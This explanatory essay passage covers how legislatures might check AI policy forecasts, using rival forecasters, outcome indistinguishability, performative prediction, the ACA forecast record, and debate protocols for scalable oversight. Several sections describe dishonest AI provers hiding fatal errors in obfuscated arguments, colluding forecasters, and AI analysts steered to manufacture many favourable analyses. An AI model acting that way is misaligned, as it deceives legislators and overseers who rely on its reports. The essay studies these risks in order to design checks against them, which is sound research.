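The contract also depends on charlatans being so cautious that they judge every offer by its worst case. A charlatan who thought the rival forecaster was probably just as ignorant might well sign. Two ignorant forecasters can collect the bonus every time by agreeing to give the same forecast. The agency has to know which probabilities the forecaster finds plausible. Barreras and Riascos suggest asking the forecaster, but a charlatan could name two that are far apart to get a bigger bonus. If the forecaster is an AI, a government would have to penalize the company selling it, since the AI itself may not care about money.

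Rival forecasters help a weak judge much as rival debaters do, because a rival can show that something better was possible. Without a rival for comparison, the judge can't tell whether a model with a 15% error rate is any good, or whether a forecaster's Brier score of 0.20 is. Both methods need at least one AI to be informed and willing to compete, and both work less well if the AIs collude or share blind spots.

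A forecaster doesn't have to find the error in its rival's argument. The challenger that couldn't find the 75 groups of parents could forecast a 1.25% fall in employment and wait. An obfuscated argument wouldn't help the proposer, because nobody would be judging arguments. But the legislature would have to pass the allowance before anyone could check the forecast.

### Tests that match the tester's own abilities

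The theorems about ignorant forecasters allow the tester unlimited computing power. In practice an agency can run only some tests, so it might ask for a model that passes all of those. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines this requirement formally. Suppose a model gives each parent a probability of leaving work. A tester receives either a parent's real outcome or one drawn at random using the model's probability for that parent. The model is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in a chosen set, the chance of a "yes" differs by at most a small amount, ε, between the two cases.

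The definition requires only that the probabilities, taken together, fit what people can observe. It therefore avoids the old puzzle of what it means to say that a particular person has a 30% chance of something that will happen once or not at all.

Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits predictions of whether patients will survive five years. At the first level, the board sees only patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the model's prediction for each of those patients. At the third, it can get the model's prediction for any patient, including invented ones. At the fourth, it can read the model's code.

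Passing the second level is nearly the same as being calibrated within many groups at once, which is much harder than ordinary calibration. A model of the child allowance could be right about parents overall while predicting too few departures among single mothers and too many among fathers. A separate test on single mothers would reveal the error. A model that passes need not be enormous, because its size grows in proportion to the size of the tests, however complicated the real causes are.

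The third level can be far harder to pass because the board can ask the model about easy cases and use the answers to check a harder case that the board couldn't have solved alone. Interactive proofs use a similar method. Under a plausible assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks, any model that passes these tests must, in some situations, be vastly more complex than the tests. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to put their own questions to a model, instead of receiving only a list of its past predictions. The same would apply to an AI policy adviser.

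Even so, a wrong model can pass every test the agency can run. Suppose half of all parents are certain to leave work and half are certain to stay, but no feasible calculation can distinguish the two groups. A model that gives every parent a 50% chance is wrong about each of them, and the agency has no way to find out. The error hardly matters for estimating the total cost of the allowance, which would be about right. It would matter more if the legislature wanted to know which families needed extra help.

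The agency also needs real outcomes to compare with the made-up ones. It has plenty for parents under existing benefits, but a model could pass every test on those outcomes and still be wrong about what the same parents would do under an allowance not yet enacted.

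## Why social predictions may leave nothing to check

If the legislature passes the allowance, researchers can count how many parents have jobs ten years later, but that count won't show whether the challenger's forecast of a 1.25% fall in employment was right. The fall is the difference between that count and the number of parents who would have had jobs if the legislature had voted the allowance down, which nobody can observe.

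Sceptics about social prediction think that a policy forecast, unlike a finished sudoku, doesn't contain everything needed to check it. They think checking a forecast may be no easier than making it, or may be impossible, because a country can try only one policy at a time, forecasts change people's behaviour, results come late, and people disagree about what counts as a good result.

### A country can try only one policy at a time

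Economists describe this problem with potential outcomes. Each parent has two. Y(1) is 1 if the parent would work under the allowance and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for a country without the allowance. The effect on that parent is Y(1) − Y(0), and the effect on employment is the average of these differences. But each parent lives under only one policy, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. The other is the parent's counterfactual outcome.

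Suppose 15% of children are poor today. The AI's predicted 40% cut means that in ten years 9% will be poor with the allowance and 15% without it. Ten years later, with the allowance in place, the rate is 10%. If poverty would otherwise have stayed at 15%, the allowance cut it by a third and the AI was nearly right. If an economic boom would have brought it down to 11% anyway, the allowance cut it by only 9%. The official statistics are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one happened.

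Collecting more data doesn't help. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size. A survey of every parent in the country would still record only one outcome for each parent.

The best way to check a social prediction is to run an experiment. If a lottery decides which families get a cash benefit, the losers show roughly what would have happened to the winners without it. But a lottery among a few thousand families can't show what would happen to wages and rents if every family got the benefit.

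### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists fit their models to data on how people behaved under past policies. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that people's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the patterns in that data. This is known as the Lucas critique. Suppose an earlier benefit lasted one year, and almost all working parents kept their jobs because they would have struggled to get them back afterwards. A model fitted to that year's data would predict the same for a permanent allowance, though parents who could count on the money might choose differently. Economists usually reply by modelling something that policy doesn't change, such as how parents weigh income against time with their children. That works if they model it correctly, but their evidence for it also comes from behaviour under the old policies.

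Publishing a forecast can change the outcome too. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned the problem into a branch of machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Let θ be a model and D(θ) the data that people produce once they have reacted to its predictions. The model's performative risk is

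Risk(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

Here ℓ measures the error on one case, Z, and E is the average over cases. The formula differs from the usual one in machine learning only in that θ also determines the distribution of the data.

Suppose an AI publishes an estimate of the chance that each nursery will close within a year of the allowance starting, and gives every nursery the same figure. Parents who see a high figure move their children elsewhere, which makes closure more likely. Suppose the true chance is therefore 10% plus eight-tenths of the published figure.

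| Published chance | Nurseries that close | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The 50% forecast makes itself true. An AI that starts at 20% will also reach 50% if its developers keep retraining it on the results. After the 20% forecast, 26% of nurseries close, so the retrained AI forecasts 26%. About 31% then close, and so on until the forecast and the outcome meet at 50%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because no other model would do better on the data it produced. They also work out when retraining reaches a stable point. It does in this example because each extra point in the forecast adds less than one point to the closures. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a survey of such methods, describes a version that slows the retraining to prevent large jumps, though with nurseries every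 round would take a year.

A stable forecast needn't be good. The 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated and has the worst Brier score in the table, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which retraining likewise settles on the worst possible model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes the alternative goal, the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest risk on the data it causes. But here forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, so an AI that developers rewarded for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the forecast that leads 10% of nurseries to close over the one that leads 90% to close.

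Even so, Morgenstern was too pessimistic. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence an outcome and still match it. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can find such forecasts efficiently, without knowing beforehand how people will react and even if they react abruptly. Like Foster and Vohra's ignorant forecaster, Perdomo's chooses its forecasts partly at random. For example, a government might prevent a recession whenever the published chance is above 50%, with a recession always following otherwise. A forecaster that tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 49% or 51% will then forecast 50% on average, and a recession will follow half the time.

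This restores calibration, but it doesn't help a verifier much. Perdomo notes that someone who looked only at the results might think such a forecaster was very good at predicting them and had no influence on them. An agency could test for influence by keeping the forecasts for a random half of nurseries secret and comparing closures between the two halves, but it couldn't do that with a forecast about the whole economy.

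### The Affordable Care Act

A ten-year forecast also depends on assumptions about the economy, the courts and later legislatures. If one of these assumptions fails, a wrong forecast no longer shows that the model was wrong, and a correct one may come from two errors that cancelled out. One response is to keep a copy of the model and rerun it later with the conditions that actually occurred. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, gives an idea of how well this works.

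The act widened Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and set up exchanges where people could buy private insurance with a subsidy. In March 2010, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, worked with the staff of Congress's tax committee to forecast enrolment in the exchanges. CBO (2010) predicted 8 million people in 2014, 13 million in 2015, 21 million in 2016 and 24 million by 2019. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, puts actual enrolment at about 5.5 million in 2014 and 9.5 million in 2015. During 2016, CBO estimated that year's enrolment at 12 million, according to Porter (2016). The American Action Forum's *Comparing ACA Projections to Actual Performance* gives a figure of 10.7 million for 2020.

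In June 2012 the Supreme Court effectively let each state decide whether to expand Medicaid. A month later, CBO's *Estimates for the Insurance Coverage Provisions of the Affordable Care Act* lowered the 2022 forecast for Medicaid and a related children's programme by 6 million people, and raised the forecasts for the exchanges and the uninsured by 3 million each. The ruling therefore doesn't explain the low enrolment in the exchanges. If CBO was right about its effects, enrolment would have been even further below the original forecast without it.

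One fairly clear cause of the shortfall is that CBO overestimated the decline in employer insurance. In 2010 it expected the act to leave 3 million fewer people with such insurance by 2016, and it later raised this to 6 million. KFF's *Assessing ACA Marketplace Enrollment* found no sign of such a decline, and people with affordable insurance at work couldn't get the subsidies. So a verifier can sometimes find a mistaken step even when nobody can check the whole forecast.

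It is harder to say how wrong CBO was about the number of people without insurance. The CBPP, a left-leaning think tank, notes that CBO predicted that 7.6% of people under 65 would be uninsured in 2016, and the actual figure was 10.4%. To allow for the ruling, the CBPP used an estimate that 4 to 5 million more people would have had insurance if every state had expanded Medicaid. This raises the prediction to 9.4% and leaves an error of one percentage point. Using CBO's figure of 3 million instead, although it was for 2022, raises the prediction only to about 8.7% and leaves an error of 1.7 points. Choosing between the two adjustments would require knowing what would have happened if every state had expanded Medicaid.

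Later laws made the deficit forecast even harder to test. CBO had predicted that the act and a companion bill would reduce deficits by $143 billion over ten years. That included $70 billion from a new insurance scheme for long-term care and $32 billion from a tax on expensive health plans. Congress repealed the scheme in 2013 and the tax in 2019, before either had taken effect. It also reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero, starting in 2019. CBO had warned that its longer-term calculations assumed the law would stay unchanged, which it said was often not the case for major legislation.

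In a later review, CBO gave another reason why nobody can check the $143 billion. Much of the act's effect is mixed into spending on older programmes. For example, some people who already qualified for Medicaid before the act joined after it passed, and CBO says it is impossible to tell which of them would have joined anyway. Porter reports that by 2016 so much had changed that CBO stopped estimating the act's cost separately.

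CBO could at least check its forecasts of the subsidies for new Medicaid enrollees and exchange customers. Its 2010 forecast was 14% too high for 2014 and 2015 combined and 43% too high for 2016. Its May 2013 forecast, made after the ruling, was 14% too low for the first two years and 29% too high for 2016. A forecast that takes account of the ruling can still be far off. However, the May 2013 forecast isn't quite the same as a rerun of the 2010 model with the ruling included, because CBO had also updated its data and methods.

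Comparing rival forecasts gives a clearer result, since the same ruling and economy affected all of them. CBO's forecast for 2014 and 2015 was much closer than the forecasts three other organisations made in 2010. For 2016 it was about as good as their average, and both were much too high. A legislature could reasonably conclude that CBO was at least as good as the alternatives, but not that any of them could forecast the act's effects accurately.

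### The same results, opposite verdicts

In 2017 the US health secretary said that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had been wrong about the Affordable Care Act's effect on cost and coverage. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities replied that CBO's record looked pretty good. They could disagree this much partly because CBO had forecast many things at once. Its forecast of exchange enrolment was far too high, but its forecast that 92% of people would have insurance was close to the actual 90%. Total spending was lower than forecast, but the American Action Forum found that the cost per enrollee was about $830 a year higher.

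People can disagree in the same way about whether a policy worked, even if they agree on every effect. Economists combine a policy's effects into one number with a social welfare function, a formula that weights each effect. Manski quotes Paul Samuelson's view that an economist can properly work out what follows from a value judgment without sharing it, but the judgment has to come from society.

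An analyst can often show how much depends on the judgment. Suppose the country has 50 million working parents, and the allowance would lift 4.2 million children out of poverty and reduce the number of parents in work by 250,000, which is the proposer's estimate of 0.5%. For the same money, the rival tax credit would lift 2.1 million children out of poverty and bring 100,000 more parents into work. The allowance therefore lifts 2.1 million more children out of poverty but leaves 350,000 fewer parents in work, or one fewer parent for every six additional children. If the challenger's estimate of 1.25% is right, the allowance leaves about one fewer parent in work for every three additional children.

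Whichever AI is right, a legislator who values one job as much as lifting two children out of poverty should choose the allowance, and one who values it as much as lifting ten should choose the tax credit. Only legislators who put the number of children between about three and six need to settle the argument over employment. Anyone with a calculator can check these thresholds, though no test can show which legislator has the right values.

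Values also affect how much evidence people should demand. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Medical trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is better. Manski points out that nothing in the theory of testing justifies these figures. A legislature that worried more about leaving children poor than about wasting money might instead allow a 10% to 20% chance of adopting a policy that is no better than the old one, and a 5% chance of missing one that is better.

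### Costly to check, or impossible to settle

The child allowance report contains five kinds of claim that people often call hard to verify, but more money or computing power would help verify only some of them.

| Claim | What stands in the way of a full check | Is there a settled answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The allowance costs $1.2 trillion | Millions of calculations | Yes, given the bill, the records and the AI's assumptions |
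| The records cover 95% of families | Finding families independently | Yes |
| Earlier benefits made some parents stop working | Nobody saw the same parents without the benefit | Only if people accept an experiment or an assumption |
| Child poverty will be 40% lower than without the allowance | A ten-year wait, and no view of the country without it | For the actual poverty rate, but not for the comparison |
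| The fall in poverty is worth the lost jobs | People want different things | No |

AI could make the first two checks much easier. Waiting ten years will reveal the actual poverty rate, but the 40% compares that rate with one that nobody will ever observe. The prediction therefore can't be checked by waiting alone, though it seemed only slow to check under the conditions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*.

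### Reporting a range instead of a number

Manski thinks analysts should admit this in their forecasts. CBO gave Congress one figure, $143 billion, for the act's first decade, though it gave a broad range for the decade after. Manski (2014) used the preliminary figure, $138 billion, to show that CBO's estimates include no measure of uncertainty. Manski calls exact predictions that rest on weak support "incredible certitude", and lists several ways researchers produce it. One is duelling certitudes, where analysts make different assumptions and reach contradictory exact answers, as the two AIs do with 0.5% and 1.25%. Another is wishful extrapolation, such as treating a one-year benefit as a guide to a permanent one.

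Manski blames incentives, since scientists reward strong findings and the public rewards simple answers. An AI trained on people's approval could easily pick up the same habit.

The remedy is to start from assumptions that nearly everyone accepts and report the whole range of answers that fit them. Suppose half of all parents received an earlier benefit, and 78% of recipients and 80% of non-recipients worked. With no further assumptions, the share who would work if everyone received the benefit could be anywhere from 39% to 89%, because nobody knows how many of the non-recipients would have worked if they had received it. By the same reasoning, the share who would work if nobody received it is between 40% and 90%. The benefit's effect on employment could therefore be anything from a fall of 51 percentage points to a rise of 49.

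Two mild assumptions narrow this range a great deal. The first is that the money wouldn't lead anyone to take a job, and the second is that recipients, who tend to be poorer, would be no more likely to work than other parents under the same policy. Under these assumptions, between 78% and 79% of parents would work if everyone received the benefit, and between 79% and 80% would work if nobody did. The benefit would therefore reduce parents' employment by between zero and 2 percentage points, or at most 2.5%. To get an exact answer of 2 points, an analyst would have to assume that the two groups were alike to begin with, which is much harder to believe. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, because stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

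A weak verifier can check this range far more easily than the proposer's model. It has to look up three figures, do some arithmetic and decide whether it believes two assumptions. People who disagree about the model's technical choices may still accept the range, which Manski sees as one of its main advantages. But someone who thought the money would help parents pay for childcare and go back to work would reject the first assumption. The range also describes the earlier benefit, so applying it to the allowance requires the further assumption that parents would respond similarly.

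The main objection is that an honest range may be too wide to use. Both 0.5% and 1.25% lie inside this one, so it can't be used to tell whether the proposer or the challenger is right. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach to missing survey answers in 1954, but later decided that the errors it allowed for were too large to be useful. On the economics website VoxEU, Manski reported that academics usually liked the idea of CBO giving ranges, but that there were doubts about whether legislators would understand them. He suggested describing the range simply as how much the estimate changes when the assumptions change.

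A legislature can still decide when the predicted range is wide. Manski favours minimax regret, a rule for choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose the legislator who thinks one job is worth lifting two children out of poverty uses this rule. If the allowance does not reduce employment, choosing the tax credit instead would be a loss equivalent to failing to lift 1.9 million children out of poverty. If the allowance cuts employment by 2.5%, choosing it would be a loss equivalent to 0.6 million children. The legislator would therefore choose the allowance, without estimating how likely either case is. A legislator who thought the 2.5% fall was very likely could reasonably reject the rule and choose the tax credit.

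## Whether policy arguments can be divided into parts that tolerate error

Nobody can check a forecast of the allowance's effect on employment by waiting, so a legislature has to judge the argument for the forecast. A dishonest AI can hide a fatal error in that argument, so that its opponent knows the error exists but can't locate it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and doesn't have to locate the error. This works if an honest AI can divide its own argument so that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole. Much of the disagreement about debate is now over how often that is possible.

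### A debate about probabilities

One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, starts by giving the probability that the answer is right, and the prover gets a small payment that is larger the higher this probability is. Each round then has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into sub-claims.
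2. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
3. If these new probabilities imply that the old one was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the gap. If the old one was wrong in the other direction, the prover loses points.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover and estimator receive zero-sum scores based on how far the estimator's probability was from that judgment.

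The proposer claimed that employment would fall by 0.5% in each of 10,000 groups of parents, but in 75 of the groups everyone would stop working. An estimator that doesn't know which 75 can give each group's claim a 99.25% chance of being true. If each percentage point of error is worth one point, a prover that picks a group and says the estimator's figure is too low gains 0.75 points in 9,925 of the groups and loses 99.25 points in the other 75. These gains and losses cancel exactly, so a prover that doesn't know where its own error is gains nothing on average. It gets only the initial reward, which is close to zero if the estimator gave the prover's answer a low probability.

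Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this in general. For any dishonest prover, some estimator with only moderately more computing power than the prover can give probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. This is a version of outcome indistinguishability, the standard Dwork and colleagues proposed for testing forecasts.

### What an honest prover has to supply

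A dishonest estimator could use the same trick. If the claims about all 10,000 groups are true, the estimator could give each one a probability of 99.25% and insist that the overall claim is almost certainly false. An honest prover could then show only that the estimate for one group was 0.75 percentage points too low, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. A way of dividing a claim is ρ-stable if changing the probability of every sub-claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. Suppose ρ is 4 and the estimator gives a true claim only a 20% chance, which is 80 points too low. Unless it contradicts itself, it must be at least 20 points off on one of the sub-claims. The prover picks that sub-claim, and in the next round the estimator must be at least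 5 points off on one of that sub-claim's own parts. Each round's points are worth four times as much as the last round's, so the estimator loses whatever it gained from early false estimates when it contradicts itself or when a person judges the final claim.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments from honest and dishonest provers alike, because it can't distinguish the two cases. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing from an unstable argument, but an honest prover that has only an unstable argument also loses. In interactive-proof terms, the protocol needs stability for completeness but not for soundness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for arguments that rest on human judgment, and Chen, Kalai and Xi take the same view of robustness.

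The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its proof of the theorem contained an error. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors on the July 2026 version.

Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, was impressed by the mathematics. But in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes wrote that the result shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always have achieved soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was recognising which of those arguments were honest, and Barnes doesn't think the new protocol solves the original examples. Irving agreed with the comment. Barnes also conceded that the honest side in the physics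 debates may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

### The example of the 99 papers

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The prover divides its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The challenger can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, and if the objection is correct, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, giving some a higher chance than others, and the debate continues with that one until a person judges the last claim.

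Their example is an AI doing social science that claims a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the AI says 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so the AI must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore exposes a false sub-claim at least one time in four, and checking ten exposes one about 95% of the time.

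If the AI says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false sub-claim is enough to overturn the conclusion. A random pick might have only a one in fifty chance of finding that sub-claim, and the challenger would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. Under the protocol, the challenger doesn't have to check any of them, because it can win by pointing out how sensitive the argument is to a single error.

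Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. It equals ρ in the definition of stability.

| Argument | Smallest sets that would overturn it | ρ |
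|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | Any 17 of the 66 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | Any 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| Ten steps, all necessary | Any 1 of the 10 | 10 |
| 18 of 21 studies support the claim | Any 8 of the 18 | 18/8, or 2.25 |

The challenger can also use the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. The false sub-claims have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the challenger picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. It only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not judge whether they are true.

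This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for every question instead of on average, honesty is each AI's best strategy whatever the other does, and the protocol can handle more sub-claims at a time. The bound on the estimator's computing power contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a round. This factor is about a billion with ten sub-claims and more than 10^89 with 99.

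### The cost of going deeper

A paper's correctness usually depends on further claims. Suppose each of the 99 papers rests on 99 claims, and each of those on another 99. The bottom level then has 970,299 claims. If ρ is 4 at each of the three levels, one run of the debate has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, chance of following the error to the bottom. About 190 runs would catch a false conclusion 95% of the time. Each run ends with one human judgment, so people would make 190 judgments instead of 970,299. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but the AIs would have to write out all 970,299 claims.

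The number of runs grows quickly with depth. With five levels instead of three, it would be about 3,070.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better under the same conditions. If a checker has to be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the conclusion is true or false, it must ask for at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* human judgments, where *d* is the number of levels. In the example above, 95% reliability requires at least 58 judgments. The proof shows that whichever bottom claims the checker tends to ask about, there is a set of claims that it will probably miss and that would overturn the conclusion.

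This lower bound treats human judgment as a black box. The checker can ask what a person would say about a claim, but it can't examine how the person reaches that answer. The sum-check protocol avoids such limits, but using it here would require something like reading the code of a person's mind, which Li and colleagues think implausible. The bound also assumes that every bottom claim involves a different question and that the challenger can learn the answers only by asking people. A challenger that already knew which claim was false could name it, and Li and colleagues suggest looking for protocols that use such knowledge.

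### Chains and independent evidence

These protocols don't help with a chain of ten necessary steps. Three levels of such chains lead to 1,000 claims at the bottom, and the debate would take about 3,000 runs to reach 95% reliability, so checking all 1,000 would be quicker. The allowance's cost calculation is a chain of this kind, since one wrong total makes the result wrong, but interactive proofs already suit calculations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar division, with machine-checked proofs for claims that need precision and debate for claims that rest on messy evidence.

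The employment forecast is messier, and the AI could argue for it in two ways. It could rely on one very good study. The forecast would then depend on four assumptions: the study measured employment correctly, the parents who got the benefit were comparable to those who didn't, a permanent allowance would work like the study's temporary benefit, and today's parents would behave like the parents of that time. If any of these is false, the forecast fails. The AI could instead cite 21 studies from different countries, 18 of which found a fall of less than 1%. Then ρ is 2.25, and five random picks would expose a false conclusion about 95% of the time.

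Most real arguments would combine the two. Suppose the forecast has three necessary links and each rests on 21 studies like these. The sensitivities of the two levels multiply to 3 × 2.25 = 6.75, so 19 runs would be enough, whereas checking every study would take 63 checks. A short chain therefore does little harm if every link has plenty of support.

A legislature can also make an argument more stable by asking a less precise question. Suppose the proposer of the obfuscated argument, which has 10,000 groups, claims that employment will fall by less than 1.25%. Errors in about 75 groups could make the claim false, so ρ is about 133 and a judge would need to check about 400 groups. But a legislator who values one job as much as lifting one child out of poverty should prefer the allowance to the tax credit as long as employment falls by less than 4%. About 350 groups would have to be wrong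 to overturn the claim that the fall is below 4%, so ρ drops below 30 and the judge would need to check only about 85 groups.

The best theoretical support for stable arguments comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts by taking a vote among their outputs. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the same construction gives a stable argument whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the argument. They don't know how often people could find such evidence, or whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

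For example, the 21 studies might all compare families who applied for a benefit with families who didn't. Checking one study at random will expose this flaw if people can recognise it. Otherwise they will miss it in every study, and the 18 favourable studies will protect them from it no better than one would.

### What people would say about each part

Both protocols use human judgment to settle the claims at the bottom of the argument. A successful debate therefore establishes that people would accept the argument's conclusion if they judged every part of it, but they could still be wrong about what will happen to employment.

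In an earlier example, a proposer made 200 small modelling choices that each shrank the estimated job loss a little, until 1.25% had become 0.5%. A judge who looks at any one of these choices alone may well find it reasonable. The argument would then pass every run of the debate, although the forecast is wrong. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary raised a similar worry that the prover, who writes the sub-claims, could phrase them to suit people who find pleasant claims more believable than unpleasant ones. Irving called such systematic errors a big issue, since a debate is no more reliable than a full check by the same people.

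Random mistakes also cause trouble, because each run provides only weak evidence. If people misjudge 1% of the bottom claims in the three-level example, a true conclusion would fail about two of the 190 runs, and a false one might fail only about five. Having several people judge each claim would remove most of these random mistakes.

### Whether real arguments are stable

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tested how much social science conclusions depend on choices that all seem reasonable. They gave 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the teams' 1,253 statistical models showed a significant negative effect, 17% showed a significant positive one, and over half showed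 neither. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, making 89 in total. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

Breznau and colleagues then looked for the choices that had caused the disagreement. They recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, along with the researchers' expertise and beliefs, but these factors left 95% of the variation in the results unexplained. If that is right, the sensitivity comes from many small choices and their combinations, which makes the task harder for a challenger that has to identify a single one. However, the effects of 107 decisions are hard to separate with only 71 teams that produced numerical results, so some decisions may have mattered more than the analysis could show.

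The disagreement may also look worse than it was. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were really testing several hypotheses, because they could choose among different measures of immigration and six kinds of policy, from pensions to housing. Immigration might well affect support for some of these policies and not others. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, not to find the best possible test. Requiring an AI in a debate to state exactly which measure and which policy it means would remove some of the disagreement, but a legislature's questions usually start out as vague as the one these teams received.

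*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports a broader and more encouraging test. For each of 100 published studies, at least five analysts each reanalysed the data behind one claim. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses and the opposite one in 2%, and the rest found no effect or were inconclusive. But only 34% of the reanalyses found an effect of about the same size, or 57% with a tolerance four times as wide. On this evidence, if one analyst concluded that an allowance reduces employment, a second would usually agree, but they would often disagree about whether the reduction is 0.5% or 1.25%.

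None of these studies measured how much a conclusion depends on a single step. Gao and Xiao (2026) come closer in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. They first had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about the trading of one investment fund. For one hypothesis, whether the agents measured trading volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in the results. For another, no single choice explained more than 14%.

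Gao and Xiao then had AI agents list the defensible ways of analysing the data behind ten published papers, discard the invalid ones and run the rest. They counted a paper's conclusion as surviving an analysis if the effect kept its direction and remained statistically significant. Depending on the paper, the main conclusion survived between 0% and 78% of the analyses. In one paper, the effect kept its direction in 95% of the analyses, but the conclusion survived only 3% of them. The decisive choice was how to group the observations when calculating the margin of error. This resembles a chain with a weak link, but ten papers from one management journal aren't enough to tell how common the pattern is in policy research.

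AI makes it easy to produce many analyses, but they aren't necessarily independent. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 AI analyses on three datasets and had another AI discard the unsound ones. They told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and told others to look hard for support. Even among the analyses that remained, the second group supported the hypothesis more often, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports similar results in four fields, including political science, for AI agents assigned opposing beliefs. A dishonest prover could therefore produce 18 favourable analyses that each look sound. A judge who counted them as 18 independent lines of evidence would think the argument was far more stable than it is.

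### Judging an argument one step at a time

Even a stable argument is useful only if people can judge its parts separately. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether they can, using film reviews, in an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

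With two levels of argument, this method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. That is fairly good soundness, but the method rejected more than half of the true claims, and the arguments averaged only about four steps. The researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the data, and with another reasonable setting, only 60% of accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and under a rule that rejects an argument if one step fails, each such disagreement could cause a rejection.

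Some errors weren't visible in any single step. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made it clear that they were adults, but no short quotation did. In other cases, the sub-claims left out something essential, and judges didn't notice because the second expert could only quote the review, not point out what was missing. A policy argument could mislead in the same way if each sub-claim rested on an accurate quotation from a study but the argument left out that the country in question already had free childcare.

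The experiment is small and exploratory. The researchers knew its purpose when they wrote the claims, and they think larger trees and better instructions would help. Someone repeating it could also replace the weakest-link rule with one that tolerates a few failed steps, which would be more consistent with stability.

### The first attempt to train AIs this way

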